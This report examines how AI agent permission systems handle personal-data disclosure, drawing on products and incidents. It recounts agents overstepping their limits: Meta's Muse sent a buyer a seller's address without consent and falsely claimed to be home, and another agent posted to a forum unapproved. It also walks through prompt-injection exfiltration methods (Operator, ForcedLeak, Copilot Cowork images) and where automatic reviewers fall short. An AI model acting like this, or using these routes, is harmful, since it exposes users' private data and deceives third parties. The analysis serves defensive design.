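# Should AI agents ask before they disclose personal data? Information disclosure as a separate class of action in agent permission systems

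## What does an agent permission system control, and what counts as a disclosure?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools in a loop, without a person reviewing every step. The software developer Willison (2025) gives a similar definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools are programs and services such as a mail search, a file reader or a web browser. A permission system is the software around the model that determines which tool calls may run, which need the user's approval first, and which are blocked.

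The model only writes text. At each turn it receives the user's request, a list of available tools and a record of earlier steps, and it writes either an answer or a tool call, which is one request to a program or service. A surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. That instruction leads to a mail search, a retrieval and a write to disk. Each call passes through the surrounding program, which can stop it.

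### Four controls on tool calls

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, has four main controls, and Codex, OpenAI's counterpart, has close equivalents.

Permission rules decide in advance how to handle matching calls. An allow rule lets the call run without a question, an ask rule forces a question, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule for every command that begins with `aws` therefore blocks even an `aws` command that a narrower allow rule permits. Claude Code enforces these rules whatever the model tries to do, but it matches them against the text of the command, and the same command can be written in different ways. Anthropic warns that a rule meant to limit a download command to GitHub misses the same download when an option comes before the address or a variable holds the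 address.

A permission prompt is a question that the user must answer before a tool call runs. When Claude Code wants to run a project's tests, the prompt shows a short description and the exact command, and the user can approve once, refuse, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again". The last option creates a standing permission, which is an approval given once that covers later tool calls. For a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), Claude Code saves the approval in a settings file, so it still applies in future sessions on the same project.

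A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the operating system limits what a running command can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default. Claude Code's sandbox is itself off by default and covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in tools for fetching pages and searching the web run outside it. When the sandbox is on, a relay program checks the name of each site a command contacts against a list of approved names. Anthropic notes that the relay does not inspect encrypted traffic by default, so it checks where that data is going but not what it contains.

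The remaining control is an automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks tool calls in place of the user. Recent versions of Claude Code start most interactive sessions with the reviewer on. In Codex, the user has to switch it on, and it reviews only actions that already needed approval.

### Side effects and disclosures

These controls were developed around side effects, which are changes that a tool call makes to files, accounts, money or running programs. The labels that tools carry reflect this emphasis. Model Context Protocol (2026), the blog of a common standard through which programs offer tools to agents, describes four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool modifies anything, whether the modification destroys something, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. Only the last hint concerns where information goes, and the blog presents it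 largely as a reason to distrust what comes back. A tool from a trusted source that carries the "read-only" hint may run without confirmation.

The products follow a similar logic. Codex can ask for approval when a call to a connected app is marked as having side effects. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists reads as the only actions that run without asking in Manual mode, the strictest of Claude Code's everyday settings.

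A disclosure occurs when information reaches a recipient who did not already have it, whatever kind of tool call carried it. The word does not imply wrongdoing, since giving a courier a home address is a disclosure and is also what the errand requires. A disclosure also does not have to change anything on the user's side. Five calls show how disclosing information differs from changing something on the user's side.

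| Tool call | Does it change anything? | Does it reveal anything? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a local file | Yes, the file is gone | No | Nobody |
| Search the web for a named person's diagnosis | No | Yes, the name, the illness and the link between them | The search company, and anyone who can see the query on its way |
| Fetch a web address with a customer number in it | Nothing of the user's | Yes, the number | The site's operator, and any analytics service it uses |
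| Email a public timetable | Yes, a message goes out under the user's name | Nothing private | The recipient, who could have looked it up |
| Email a home address | Yes, a message goes out under the user's name | Yes, where someone lives | The recipient, and anyone the recipient forwards it to |

Deleting the file is the most drastic action in the table, but it discloses nothing. A system that classifies actions by their side effects treats the search and the page fetch as reading, although both send information out. A search sends the query to a search company. A page fetch sends the site the full address that the agent requested, and websites commonly keep those addresses in their logs, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains.

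The two emails have the same side effect. A rule that refers only to the tool ("ask before sending mail") treats them alike, though most people would want to be asked about one and not the other. Strictly, the timetable is a disclosure as well if the recipient had never seen it. It is a harmless one, and the definition needs to admit harmless cases, because what makes a disclosure acceptable is the particular information and the particular recipient. (The table leaves out the company that runs the model, which usually receives whatever the agent reads. The user accepted that recipient by choosing the product.)

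Software can recognise outbound actions more easily than disclosures. An outbound action is any tool call that sends data outside the user's machine or the agent's isolated computer, including a web search or a page request. Four of the five calls in the table are outbound actions. So is a check for software updates, which reveals almost nothing to the server. Deciding which outbound actions disclose something that matters requires knowing what the data contains, where it came from and what the recipient already knows.

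Anthropic's default rules for Claude Code's automatic reviewer block "Sending sensitive data to external endpoints" and allow "Read-only HTTP requests", which include ordinary page fetches. Fetching a web address that contains a customer number fits both descriptions, so the reviewer can apply the right rule only if it detects the number and identifies what it is.

### Where a check can sit

Private data has to enter the agent's working text before the agent can pass it on, so a permission system can intervene when the agent reads the data, when it sends something, or in between.

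A check on reading is the most dependable of these where it applies, because a model cannot repeat a medical letter that it never opened. But an agent that cannot open the letter also cannot do any job that needs it. Once the agent has the data, the check does not control what the agent does with it. Christodorescu and colleagues call access control a "gate" for this reason. They describe a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload software to one particular server. The rule has to let the agent read the key, but it does not stop the agent from sending the key elsewhere.

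A check on sending examines either the destination or the contents of an outbound action. The simplest version is a list of trusted destinations, but OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites forward requests elsewhere, so a link can start at a trusted site and end at an attacker's. For ChatGPT, the company instead built a check on the exact address. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations collects addresses that are already public, and the agent may load those automatically, because an address that exists independently of the user is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. This check would normally catch an address made up to carry a customer number, but it would allow the address of a public page about a rare disease, even though the choice to fetch that page may reveal something about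 the user.

A check between reading and sending uses what the agent has read to decide what it may send. A coarse version, described in Model Context Protocol, blocks tools that can reach outside systems in any session that has accessed private data. This rule is easy to enforce but restrictive, because an agent that has opened one private email can no longer search the web. Finer versions label each piece of data and keep the label attached as the data is used, a technique that computer scientists call information-flow control.

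The path data takes from source to recipient matters because an agent may be allowed to read data and to send messages without being allowed to send that data. Suppose a woman lets an agent read her calendar to find free slots and email her colleagues to propose them. A colleague asks why Thursday afternoon is impossible, and the agent answers that she has an appointment at an oncology clinic. The calendar was on the list of things the agent could read and the colleague was on the list of people it could email, so both checks passed. But she never agreed to let the agent tell colleagues about her appointments, and neither list gave her a way to allow or forbid it.

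The gap widens as people connect more accounts. A user who lets an agent read five sources and write to ten recipients has given fifteen approvals but opened fifty routes from a source to a recipient. Listing the fifty routes would not be enough either, because a user may want to share only some of what a source contains. In the calendar case, the user wants her colleague to learn that Thursday is taken, but not why.

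### Two causes of unwanted disclosure

The oncology reply leaked data without an attacker. When an attacker is involved, the usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. This works because the user's request and the text of a web page reach the model in the same stream, and models cannot reliably identify the source of each instruction.

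Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser. A user asked it to investigate a problem report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Malicious text in the report led the agent to an attacker's page. The agent then followed instructions to open the settings page of another site, where the user was already logged in, and copy personal details from there into a text box on the attacker's page, which captured them immediately. This kind of theft requires three things, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta", as Model Context Protocol recounts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside.

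The other cause is the agent's own misjudgment. The content is benign and the user's request is legitimate, but the agent reveals more than it should while answering. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) studied this in research agents that combine private company documents with web searches. They built 1,001 multi-step research tasks, most of which mix the two sources, and gave a second language model only the agent's web queries, in order. In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 traffic growth of Lee's Market, then finds the figure and uses "15%" in its next query, which is about a different point. Someone who sees all three queries can work out that the company's online traffic grew by 15% that year, though no single query reveals this.

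When the agent used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, the observer recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of runs. The tasks were built to tempt the agent into leaking, and the observer saw every query, so this stress test does not estimate everyday leakage. Putting private details into a query is often a good way to find things, and training the model only to answer more accurately made the leakage worse.

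The two causes need different defences. A filter for hostile instructions would miss the calendar example and the Lee's Market searches, because neither contained any. Better judgment by the model would help in both of those cases, but it protects less well against an attacker, who can keep rewriting the hidden text until it works. Stolen data also has to reach the attacker, often at an address unconnected to the task, while a misjudged disclosure tends to go to a colleague or search engine that the agent had good reason to contact. A check at the moment of sending could in principle catch either kind of disclosure, if whoever makes the check can recognise what is being sent.

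In many products, the user answers the agent's permission prompts, and users have limited patience. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through prompts without thinking. An agent that asked before every outbound action would interrupt the user for each search, while one that asked only before side effects would send a search query containing the user's diagnosis without asking. The question is therefore whether disclosure should be a class of action with its own rules, separate from side effects, and whether, when and how an agent should get the user's confirmation before disclosing personal data.

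## What do today's agents check before data leaves?

Agent permission systems began by checking actions with side effects, but by late 2026 several also check actions that only send information out. A channel check looks at the kind of tool that carries the data, a destination check looks at who will receive it, and a content check looks at what it reveals. Suppose an agent is about to fetch a page whose address contains a customer number. A channel check stops the request because it uses a fetch tool. A destination check stops it if nobody has approved the site, and a content check stops it if the software detects the number.

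### Claude Code when the user answers the prompts

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, fetching a web page and searching the web need permission. Neither changes anything on the user's side, so Claude Code asks about more than side effects. It does not ask before reading or searching files inside the project folder, or before running a fixed set of read-only shell commands, such as those that list a folder or print a file.

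Before Claude Code fetches a page, it asks the user to approve the site rather than the full address. If the user picks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a standing permission for the whole site. The agent may then fetch any address on that site, including one that contains a customer number. Claude Code accepts no permission rule that matches the full address of a fetch. A user who wants to check the full address has to write a hook, a small program that inspects each call before it runs.

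When a user approves a site for page fetches, Anthropic also lets shell commands inside the sandbox contact that site, unless an administrator has locked the sandbox settings. Those commands can upload as well as download, so permission to read a site's pages can also become permission to send files to it.

Rules for web searches are even coarser, because they can only allow or block the search tool as a whole. The same standing permission covers a search for the weather and a search for a named person's diagnosis. Each call can send up to eight queries to Anthropic's search service.

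A few checks test for disclosure in actions that otherwise count as reading. On Windows, a read-only command triggers a prompt if it names a file on another machine, because opening such a file can send the user's Windows credentials to that machine. A command that lists running programs triggers a prompt if its options might print those programs' environment variables, where developers often keep secret keys. These exceptions each guard against one known leak and don't form a general rule about what a command reveals.

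### Claude Code when a model answers them

By default, users no longer see most of these questions. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14, with an automatic reviewer deciding in the user's place. One reason it gave was that users approved 97% of permission prompts. In current versions, terminal and code-editor sessions start in auto mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

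In Claude Code's auto mode, permission rules apply first. Reads and edits inside the project folder then go ahead, and the reviewer checks nearly everything else, including page fetches. The one remaining check on reading is that Claude Code prompts the user for permission the first time the agent's file tools try to open something outside the project folder.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results that tools return. This keeps hostile text in a web page away from the reviewer and stops the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action. But it also means the reviewer has to recognise private data without seeing where it came from. If the agent emails a colleague about a clinic appointment, the reviewer can read the email but not the calendar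 entry it was based on. If the agent uploads a file, the reviewer may see little more than the file's name.

Anthropic sorts auto mode's blocking rules by whether the user can override them. The reviewer lifts "soft" blocks, such as those on overwriting a shared project's history or deploying software to production, if the user has asked for exactly that action. A "hard" block stays in place whatever the user has written. Anthropic ships one hard rule, which covers data exfiltration (sending private data somewhere it should not go). To do this anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Auto mode is stricter about disclosure than about many kinds of destruction, which is defensible because developers can often restore deleted work from a copy but cannot undo a disclosure.

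Less blatant disclosures fall under rules that the user's own words can satisfy. By default, Anthropic has the reviewer block sensitive details in anything the agent sends, uploads or publishes to other people, unless the user's message authorised "those details for that recipient". Some cases require more precision:

- If the agent has pulled live personal data from an online service, such as an email address or account number, it may put that data in a public or private problem report only when the user has named both the details and the recipient.
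- If material comes from a file or folder that is plainly sensitive, such as a browser profile or an export of user data, it may enter a code upload or an online post only when the user has named both the source and the destination.
- If a link to a public paste or diagram service carries the shared content inside the address itself, the agent may post that link only when the user has named the service.

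These rules come closer than anything else in the product to treating disclosure as its own class of action. They depend on which information goes to whom, not on whether a call changes a file. Anthropic's first test would give the right result for the oncology reply described earlier, because the user never authorised sharing that detail with that colleague. But Anthropic's examples of sensitive details (internal file paths, code names and account identifiers) come from software work, so a model reading the rules has to infer that a medical appointment also counts.

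The rules also depend on which destinations count as outside. At the start of a session, only the project folder and the online storage already linked to it count as trusted. Organisations can add to these by describing their trusted sites and storage in plain language. They can also list where sensitive data is kept and which audiences may receive it, and the reviewer then blocks transfers to any audience the entry excludes. Each entry links a source to its permitted recipients, which separate lists of readable sources and permitted recipients cannot do.

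A push, which uploads code to a shared store called a repository, is routine when the repository belongs to the user's team but a leak when anyone can read it. In August Anthropic described a new check on whether a push or a proposed code change is going somewhere public, private or trusted. The reviewer allows confidential code in a private repository but treats passwords and personal data as out of place in any repository.

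The reviewer may have difficulty telling which repositories are public. It assumes that a repository is private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that it is public. The requests that Claude Code itself sends for review leave out command results, so the reviewer can't use the result of a command that looks up the repository's status. A public repository with an ordinary name could therefore be treated as private. The rules against secrets and personal data would still apply, but the rule against publishing confidential code might not.

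Anthropic reports an internal case where the distinction worked. After a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and the user was then asked what to do.

When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and tries another approach, normally without asking the user. Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarification. Users who want to be asked before particular commands can add an ask rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode.

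### Codex and the sandbox boundary

Codex runs commands with the network off by default. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) still listed the network as blocked in both sandboxed modes at the end of August. This is a check on the channel, since Codex has to ask before running a command that needs the network, regardless of what data the command would send.

When a user turns on network access in Codex, its commands get unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate filter that limits them to listed sites. On its own systems, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

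Web search has its own setting, so Codex can search while its commands stay offline. By default, OpenAI serves results from an index it maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI presents this as a defence against hostile instructions, but it also limits disclosure, because a site's operator receives no request when Codex reads the stored copy. OpenAI still receives the query.

The version of Codex that runs in OpenAI's cloud also limits what the agent can read. Secret keys are available while a setup program installs what the project needs, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts, so the agent cannot leak them.

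Auto-review, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, is an automatic reviewer that replaces the user in approving requests at the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests the reviewer handles: commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, calls to connected apps that need approval, and visits to a new website. OpenAI designed the reviewer to block, among other things, sending private data, secrets or credentials to untrusted destinations. It rates each request by risk. Its policy always denies critical-risk actions and allows high-risk ones only with enough authorisation from the user.

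OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, receives the results of relevant tool calls along with the user's messages, while Anthropic's reviewer doesn't receive tool results. Auto-review can therefore trace a number in an outgoing message back to a file the agent opened, but it also reads any hostile text in that file, which Anthropic's design avoids.

Auto-review examines content only when an action would cross the sandbox boundary. If the user has already approved a site for commands, the agent can send it a public timetable or a customer list without review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in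 the other three. Actions inside the sandbox can disclose little when the network is off, but they can disclose more as an organisation approves more sites in advance.

### ChatGPT and Muse

ChatGPT has handled permissions differently for apps and for its browser. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested it in late May and early June 2026 with a Gmail account created for the study. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked before every action that fell under a permission, and the researchers found no way to turn the questions off or approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where the model operated a remote browser, they found no permissions to set. The agent did things without asking that required approval in chat, such as opening Gmail. A user who refused an action in the app could in effect have allowed it through the browser.

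OpenAI also attaches warnings to whole features. Its *Elevated Risk labels* explains that some connections to apps and the web introduce risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address. Such a label helps someone decide whether to connect an account, but not whether to let the agent send a particular message.

One ChatGPT safeguard, described earlier and announced in January 2026, exists only to prevent disclosure. It lets an agent automatically load only addresses that an independent crawler has already found in public. The leak it targets is easy to miss. If a page contains an image whose address includes private data, displaying the page sends that data to the image's host. OpenAI warns users that an unverified link may share information from the conversation with another site. The warning shows the address and offers to copy the link or open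 it.

The rule is far more predictable than a model's judgment because it does not depend on recognising private data. But it covers only data carried in the address, not a form the agent fills in or an email it sends. It might also miss a secret spread over several requests. An attacker could, in principle, publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the crawler to index them all, and then have the agent load them in an order that spells a password. OpenAI describes the rule as one layer among several.

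Meta's personal agent, Muse, connects to the network through a separate program called Sentinel, which must approve everything sent to the internet. Sentinel's prompts go straight to the user without passing through the agent, so an agent hijacked by prompt injection can't describe a theft as a routine step. The approval rule also covers searches and page fetches, which a system built around side effects would miss. The user may still not notice what a message contains. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 Guardian report that Muse gave out a user's home address without permission.

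### What tools declare about themselves

When an agent uses a connected app, the permission system often relies on labels that the app's maker supplies. The Model Context Protocol's four labels, which it calls hints, are "read-only", "destructive", "idempotent" (safe to repeat) and "open-world" (deals with outside parties).

None of the four hints identifies sensitive data or disclosure. A tool that searches medical letters and a tool that looks up train times can both carry the read-only hint, although only the first returns anything private. The "open-world" hint comes closest, but it applies equally to a web search and a message to a stranger, and it doesn't show whether the tool shares the user's data.

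Products give the most weight to the hints about side effects. OpenAI's Codex requires approval for every call to a tool marked destructive, even if the tool is also marked read-only. There is no matching rule for tools that pass data to outsiders. Anthropic also supports its own marker, which lets a tool's maker require that the user be asked even when a permission rule would allow the call. A maker could use it for disclosures, but the marker does not indicate why the user must be asked.

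Even if the standard added a hint for disclosure, that hint alone could not show whether a particular call would disclose personal data. The tool's maker sets it once, before anyone has used the tool, but the same email tool may send a timetable today and a home address tomorrow. Hints could still help in combination. If one tool were labelled "returns private data" and another "passes its input to outsiders", software could detect when an agent was about to use the second after the first.

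### What researchers have proposed

Michael and Roesner examined researchers' designs as well as current products. Between April and early June 2026, they gathered 30 papers and systems by following citations from influential work. They kept the 21 that let individual users influence what an agent may do: 8 peer-reviewed publications, 12 preprints and one open-source program. They classified each by how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into rules, and how it enforces the rules.

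Only three of the 21 systems specifically aim to stop data from leaking to outsiders. In AirGapAgent, users write a policy in ordinary language and a model enforces it. A second system uses a few earlier choices to predict what a user would permit. The third, GAAP, tracks information through the code an agent writes for a task and asks the user when it needs a decision. GAAP is also the only system in the survey that guards against disclosure to the company running the agent.

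Of the other 18, twelve try to prevent unauthorised actions of any kind, including sending data out, and six define no threat. So researchers, like the companies, have mostly treated disclosure as one bad action among many and have seldom designed a permission system around it.

The survey also shows why a company cannot write one disclosure rule for everybody. Michael and Roesner imagine a product that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule is based on both the content and the recipient, but it would stop a customer from booking through a specialist travel firm and would still let an agent share the passport number of someone who never wants it shared.

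They then compared the research with five products: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent), ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. They granted each product a permission if it had one, tried tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the permission and tried again. They found that the products tended towards two extremes, either asking the user constantly or leaving decisions to an automatic reviewer that the user had little control over.

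The Claude chatbot offered the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Even with "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. When the researchers questioned it, it replied that their request had implied permission. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July.

A draft in the user's own mailbox reaches no new recipient, so a system organised around disclosure might reasonably have skipped that question. The user had also asked for the draft. Users could avoid the hidden reviewer only by blocking the tool or disconnecting it. In Codex, users could openly switch the reviewer on and off, but only for all tools in a session at once. Someone who trusted it with file edits but not with email could not use it for file edits alone.

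These tests came before the autumn's changes. Anthropic then made automatic review the default in most of its apps, which moved many more people from the first extreme towards the second.

### Channel, destination or content

| Product and setting | What it gates | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | The channel, and for page fetches also the destination | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | The destination and the content | An automatic reviewer |
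| Codex, default settings | The channel | The user |
| Codex with Auto-review | The channel, then the destination and content of any request to cross the boundary | An automatic reviewer |
| ChatGPT, connected apps (June 2026) | The channel | The user |
| ChatGPT, agent mode (June 2026) | Nothing that the user can set | Nobody outside the model, as far as the tests could show |
| ChatGPT, automatic page loads | The exact address, as a stand-in for the content | An index lookup, then sometimes the user |
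| Muse | The channel | Sentinel and the user |

The claim that permission systems gate only side effects is therefore out of date for coding agents' network access. It is more accurate for connected apps, where the standard hints still describe what a tool changes but not what it reveals.

Agents mostly ask users about channels and destinations, such as whether a command may use the network or whether the agent may visit a site. They leave judgments about content almost entirely to automatic reviewers, which are models applying rules that few users will have read. ChatGPT's link warning is a partial exception. It tells the user that conversation data may be about to leave, but the user still has to find that data in a web address. The woman with the clinic appointment could tell Claude Code in advance not to mention it, but she would have to foresee the disclosure herself. The reviewer would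 then treat her instruction as a boundary for as long as the message stayed in its record of the conversation.

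## How does personal data get out through actions the user has allowed?

A user usually approves a kind of action, such as answering messages, without specifying what the action may reveal. The agent can therefore disclose personal data without breaking any rule in its permission system. This happened to a user of Muse, Meta's personal agent, within days of its release in September 2026.

### A keyboard sale in Toronto

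Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, was selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse deal with the buyers. The Guardian spoke to both Robb and the buyer, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises its report.

Robb entered his home address as the pickup location. Separately, Muse asked for permission to handle his Marketplace messages, and he chose "Allow Always" rather than "Allow One Time".

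On Saturday, September 26, a buyer whom the Guardian calls Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse answered at once that it was, agreed on a price with him and sent him the address. Several hours later he arrived at the building with his wife and daughter.

*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) includes a timeline that Muse later gave Robb, taken from a screenshot that Robb posted. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. and wrote several times. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized from Robb's account, claiming that Robb had got tied up. Robb learned of the sale late that night, when Muse told him.

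Usman told the Guardian that he thought he was writing to Robb the whole time. Robb had assumed that Meta would mark the agent's messages as coming from Muse. Without such a mark, Usman had no reason to check whether the seller really wanted him to come.

### The permission Robb gave and the question Muse never asked

Muse took several steps to arrange the visit, and Robb had specifically agreed to only two of them.

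| Step | What Robb had agreed to |
|---|---|
| Keep his address as the pickup location | He entered it himself |
| Answer Marketplace messages without asking each time | He chose "Allow Always" |
| Accept Usman's price | Nothing specific; he expected Muse to ask before accepting an offer |
| Send Usman the address | Nothing specific |
| Invite Usman to come that evening | Nothing specific; he expected Muse to ask before arranging a visit |
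| Tell Usman that he was at home | Nothing specific |

The question Robb answered named only a channel, Marketplace messages. Muse never asked one that named the information, the recipient and the occasion, such as "Usman wants to collect the keyboard tonight. May I send him your home address?"

Sentinel, the program that approves Muse's outgoing traffic, asks the user about an action only if no existing policy authorises it, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. When he chose "Allow Always", he created a policy that authorised every later reply, whatever it contained, so he was not asked again.

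Muse's email settings divide permissions in the same way. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that people choose whether the agent may only read their mail or may also send it for them. A user can therefore refuse all sending, but can't use this setting to block only the messages that contain a home address.

### Who was at fault

Meta's explanation differed from Muse's. David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, replied to Robb on X that when Meta had looked into similar reports with users, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had "correctly asked for permission". Sood (2026) pointed out on September 28, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that this did not explain Robb's case. Muse might have overstepped its permissions or used one that Robb had already given.

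Later accounts favour the second possibility. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb went through the activity with Meta and said he learned that the standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. He said Meta intends to make the prompt clearer.

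Muse had told Robb in writing that he had given the pickup location and separately approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly treated the two together as permission to put his address in replies. "I never asked for consent," it added. A language model's explanation of its earlier behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model may be constructing a plausible explanation from the record. But the two facts Muse cited match what Robb and Meta said about the set-up.

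The explanations can also be reconciled. Singleton was describing what the software allowed, while Robb was describing what he thought he had agreed to. Muse had asked for permission to send replies but not to share the address, so Meta could truthfully say that Muse had asked for permission, and Robb could truthfully say that he had never agreed to share the address.

Arntz (2026) concludes in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* that once a user lets an agent send replies on its own, it may assume it can also reveal private details or arrange a meeting on the user's behalf. He recommends giving an agent only the access its task needs. That would have only partly helped Robb. An agent that arranges pickups has to message buyers and know the pickup location, and Muse needed little more than that to cause the problem. Arntz's suggestion of a public meeting place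 would have worked better, because Muse cannot give out a home address it does not have.

A flat ban on sending the address would also have been wrong, because a seller who offers collection from home has to give the buyer the address. Robb objected to Muse sending it before he had accepted the offer and agreed to the visit. Sending it later might have been fine if Muse had asked him first.

Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and had friends test it. He told the Guardian that Muse sent the address to five of them. If "Allow Always" was still in force, his new instruction applied only to the model, and Sentinel would have kept allowing the replies. The test suggests that telling an agent in conversation not to share something is a weaker safeguard than a rule enforced by separate software.

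Changing the settings also cannot retract information that an agent has already disclosed. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto said in Sataua (2026), *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen. The same holds for people who receive data from an agent. Usman and the five friends will still know where Robb lives even if he changes his settings in Muse.

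### Four other routes

Muse sent the address in plain words to a person it was supposed to be talking to. Data can also leave in places where a user is less likely to look.

**Search queries and web addresses.** The research agents that Gurung and colleagues tested gave away company facts through ordinary web searches. The agents had permission to search the web, and nothing compared their queries with the private documents they had just read. Such a check would have to cover the whole series of queries. An agent can also disclose private text by including it in a web address on an approved site, where the same check is missing.

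Many mail and chat programs load outside images when someone opens a message. As on a web page, loading an image sends its address, including any private text in it, to the server that hosts the image. A weakness of this kind in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, became public in May 2026. The agent could write messages without any check on where the images in them would load from.

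A user who approves such a message sees the recipient's name, but not the owner of the image server, who also receives data. Even a message that the agent sends only to its own user can leak data. The data leaves when the reader opens the message and their mail program requests the image, possibly hours after the agent's last tool call. A permission system that inspects only the agent's own web requests would miss that request.

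**Trusted destinations can change hands.** Salesforce, which makes software for keeping customer records, had a list of web destinations that its Agentforce agents could contact. In September 2025 the security firm Noma published ForcedLeak, an attack on these agents. The registration for one domain on the list had lapsed, and Noma's researchers bought the domain for a few dollars. They then showed that hidden instructions in a sales enquiry could make an agent send customer data there.

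Data could leave through web traffic to approved sites, and there was no check on whether each domain on the list still belonged to the organisation Salesforce had meant to trust. Permission given to a domain passes to its next owner, including when a user chooses "don't ask again" for a site in a coding agent. Salesforce recovered the domain and tightened its controls on where agents can send data. Noma demonstrated that the theft was possible, but did not show that a criminal had carried it out.

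In March 2026, the technology news site The Information reported an incident at Meta. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours staff without clearance could see large amounts of company and user data. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data.

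The open channel was the agent's ability to post on the forum. The engineer did not approve the post, and no one checked who would gain access to the data if someone followed the advice. The post did not have to contain anything secret to cause the exposure, so a filter that searched it for personal data might have found nothing. Because everyone involved worked for Meta, a system that looks for data leaving the company would also have had nothing to block, even though the data had reached people who were not supposed to have it.

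### The lethal trifecta

Attackers can exploit some of these routes when an agent combines access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison described this "lethal trifecta" in June 2025 for people who use tools from different makers together.

The theft fails if any of the three is missing. Without access to private data, the agent has nothing private to disclose. If it reads only trusted material, it receives no hostile instructions from outsiders. Without a way to send data out, the data reaches no one, even if the agent obeys such instructions.

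We would expect an agent with all three to be open to theft even if each tool is sound, because the weakness comes from the combination. Adding one harmless-looking tool, such as a page reader, can complete the set. Telling the model to ignore hostile instructions will probably lower the rate of successful attacks, but not to zero. Removing one of the three is therefore a more dependable defence than a filter that catches most attacks. Developers can do this by having the program around the model block outside tools once the agent has read private data.

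ForcedLeak fits these predictions well. The agent could read customer records, strangers could write sales enquiries, and data could leave through one approved site. Salesforce fixed the problem by closing that route. Comparing all five cases shows where the trifecta stops being useful.

| Case | Private data | Content from outsiders | Way out | Did it need an attacker's instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
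| Muse | A home address | Messages from buyers | Marketplace replies | No |
| Research agents | Company documents | Web pages | Search queries | No |
| Copilot Cowork | The user's work data | Text with hidden instructions | Images in messages | Yes |
| ForcedLeak | Customer records | Sales enquiries | An approved site | Yes |
| Meta's internal agent | Company and user data | None needed | A forum post that a colleague acted on | No |

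Muse had all three parts of the trifecta, so it was open to data theft by Willison's test. A dishonest buyer could have hidden instructions in a message. But Usman was an ordinary customer who wanted to buy a keyboard, and Robb recalled that Muse gave Usman the address when he asked for it. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would have let that reply through, because there was no hostile instruction.

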